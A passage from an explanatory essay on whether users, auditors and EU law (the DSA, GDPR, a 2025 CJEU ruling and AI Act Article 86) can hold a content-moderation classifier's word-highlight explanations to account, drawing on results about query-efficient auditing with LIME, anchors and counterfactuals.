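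The regions can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier separates the middle sphere from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either differs from the classifier on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is less than one case in a billion when d is 20.

These results don't apply directly to highlighted comments. The lower bound requires at least one continuous feature, and words are discrete. SHAP doesn't fit the framework because it defines neither a region nor a rule. But users face the same obstacle with text. LIME scores for the food bank comment describe how the classifier treats copies with some words removed, and other users will almost never have posted those copies. A thousand users could pool their removal notices and still be unable to tell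 an accurate highlight from an invented one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that doing so requires an auditor with more access to the model.

### What an auditor gains by choosing the texts

The ability to submit texts already makes a large difference. An auditor who has LIME's linear model for one comment can generate altered copies and count how often the linear model and the classifier agree. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the number of copies needed to estimate this rate to within Δ with probability 1 − δ:

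n = ln(2/δ) / (2Δ²)

A sample of 738 copies is enough to keep the error within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, no matter how rare such copies are among real comments. This checks only one explanation, but it doesn't require other users' cases.

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked whether explanations can let an auditor test a model with fewer queries. Their auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing only that feature sometimes changes the decision. Without explanations, the simplest approach is to test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs receive different decisions, testing 299 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

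With truthful explanations, the auditor can sometimes do much better. For a linear classifier, a single counterfactual explanation is enough to show which features the classifier uses, if it gives the nearest input with the opposite decision. The shortest path across a linear boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero.

An anchor, another kind of explanation, describes a region in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. But in an experiment with income data, typical anchors let the auditor estimate a linear model's weights more accurately with fewer than half as many queries.

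The worst case was also too pessimistic for decision trees, where the explanation is the path of yes/no tests that led to the decision. In the worst case, the auditor needs about as many queries as the tree has nodes. The averages over 1,000 runs were far lower, as these examples with trees of depth 15 show:

| Data and feature tested | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries by random testing |
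|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

These reductions don't carry over to BERT. The effect of "Muslims" depends on the rest of the comment, so the word has no fixed weight that one counterfactual could reveal. BERT also has no short decision path to disclose. The reductions also depend on the provider telling the truth. If the provider may give correct decisions but false explanations, the auditor has to verify the explanations first. By the formula above, estimating an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point takes 18,445 cases, far more than the 299 pairs that would test the feature directly. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri therefore recommend auditing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie, which agrees with the advice of Bordt and colleagues.

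Random testing works for any model. An auditor could draw 299 harmless comments that mention Muslims at random, replace "Muslims" with "Christians" and compare the decisions. If no decision changed, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the swap would change the decision on fewer than about 1% of such comments. This takes 598 queries, whereas the SHAP audit of commercial moderation services by Hartmann and colleagues took more than a million. The random test answers a much narrower question, though, and its result applies only to comments like those the auditor drew.

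Even unlimited queries don't help an auditor if the provider answers them with a different model from the one it uses on the public. For this case, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri suggest that the provider give its model to a trusted third party, which would answer the auditor's queries.

### What European law requires a platform to explain

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the provision most relevant to the removed comment. It requires hosting services, which include social networks, to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove content as illegal or as contrary to their terms. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground for removal, the reasons the content falls under that ground, and how the user can seek redress.

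On a plain reading, highlighted words alone would not meet this duty. A highlight on "Muslims" doesn't show which rule the comment broke, why it broke it or how to appeal, though it could at most form part of the facts. Article 17 also requires a justification of the decision, which need not match how the classifier reached its result. A platform could give a good reason for removing an abusive comment that its classifier had flagged only because of an identity word. The user would have no good ground for appeal, but the classifier would still be liable to flag harmless comments containing the same word.

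The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. As Bordt and colleagues explain, this is not a general right to an explanation. Removing one comment may not be significant enough, but closing an account that somebody depends on for income could be. If a moderator genuinely makes the decision, it is no longer solely automated.

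Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, before the EU's Court of Justice had settled what information this right covers. The Court did so in February 2025, in case C-203/22, about an Austrian customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over a complex formula is not enough.

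The Court did not rule on text classifiers, so applying its ruling to them is an inference. Highlighted words alone would probably not be enough, because they show neither a procedure nor a principle. The Court's use of "actually" also suggests that a plausible but unfaithful highlight would be insufficient. A tested counterfactual, such as a statement that the account would have stayed open if the posts had named a different religion, is much closer to what the Court described.

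Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out.

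Annex III covers fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, but not ordinary comment moderation. The 2026 reform of the Act added no new high-risk uses, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Article 86 therefore seems not to cover the food bank comment. It could cover an employee dismissed after a classifier used to monitor staff behaviour labels their messages hateful.

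It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). For the systems in Annex III, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an employer might argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The employee could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

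Whichever reading prevails, highlighted words alone would probably not satisfy Article 86. They might show some of the main elements of the decision, but the dismissed employee still wouldn't know whether a manager had read the messages or simply followed the classifier's score.
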